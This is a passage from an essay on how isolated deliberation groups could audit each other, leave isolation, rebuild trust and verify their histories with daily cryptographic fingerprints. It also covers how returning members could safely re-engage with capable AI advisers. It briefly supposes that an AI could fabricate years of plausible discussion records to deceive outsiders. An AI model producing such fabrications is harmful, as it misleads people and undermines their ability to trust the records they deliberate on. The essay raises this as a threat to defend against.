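If Dai's most pessimistic suspicion is right, most groups would go wrong, and occasional contests wouldn't be enough. Humanity would have to keep splitting the groups and letting the better ones grow, and somebody would have to decide which were better. Contests can settle that for engineering, but settling it for moral questions requires the judgment that the groups were meant to develop.

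Outside auditors could look for errors that nobody in the group can see, but attackers could influence the auditors or exploit their reports. Two isolated groups could instead audit each other. Halfway through its stay, each group would receive the other's discussions from the early years and criticize them in writing. No recent messages from outside would enter, but a bad argument could spread from one group to the other, so at least one more group should stay out of the exchange.

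### Leaving isolation

The organizers should be ready to enforce the end date they set at the start. A group that has learned to dismiss outsiders may see no reason to rejoin them, and the more it has drifted, the more it may want to stay. If the checks reveal serious drift, the organizers could end the stay early, but only if they agreed beforehand what would count as serious, because otherwise they could call any unwelcome conclusion drift.

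Groups that have been apart for years may no longer trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob belong to different groups, each of which has deliberated alone for a decade. Christiano thought that if either group had come to treat the other as an opponent, negotiating in good faith might be very hard until technology had matured and stopped giving either side new advantages. Alice has reason to be suspicious even if Bob is sincere, because his group would be very persuasive whether it had spent the decade looking for the truth or for the arguments that work best on her group.

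Christiano suggested that such groups share details of their history. A full record would let Alice see which objections Bob's group considered and whether anyone discussed how to influence outsiders. It would also help the two groups find when they began to disagree. If they agreed until the fourth year, when Bob's group accepted an argument that Alice's had never heard, they could discuss that argument instead of everything that followed from it.

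An AI could invent ten years of plausible discussion in an afternoon. To guard against this, each group could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its discussion record every evening. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that anyone holding the record can recompute. It needn't reveal anything about the contents, and changing a single word of the record would produce a different string. Outsiders would have to make sure that each group published only one fingerprint a day, or a group could prepare several histories and later reveal the most attractive one. Even then, the fingerprints would show only that nobody had rewritten the record afterwards. The record could still be incomplete, because members who know that outsiders will read it may have their frankest conversations where they aren't recorded.

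Reading the record is also risky, because if someone had manipulated a member of Bob's group before the group closed, the record might expose Alice to the manipulator's arguments. Two volunteers from her group could read it while living apart from the others, and the group could see how their views changed before anyone else read it.

Christiano also suggested that separated people could join new, purpose-built communities with origins that the other side trusts. For example, a few people from each group might live together for a year under a moderator both groups had approved. The experiment with mixed groups in Finland gives some reason to hope that such contact can change minds. However, only one side changed its views in that experiment, and each group might fear being the one to change this time.

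People returning to ordinary society would also encounter AI systems far more capable than any they had known. They could first learn from other people what had happened while they were away, then check which of their conclusions depended on facts that had since changed. Next they could meet people who disagreed with them. Finally, they could start using AI advisers, but only after some training and at first through a filter.

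The members should publish their conclusions before they leave and report several months later whether they still hold them. Participants in *America in One Room* became more moderate at first but eventually returned to their old views, according to PolicyEd (2022). If the members of a sanctuary did the same, it could mean that isolation had misled them or the pressures they had escaped were acting on them again. Members who changed their minds should explain why, and the public should read their explanations before voting on whether to ratify the result.
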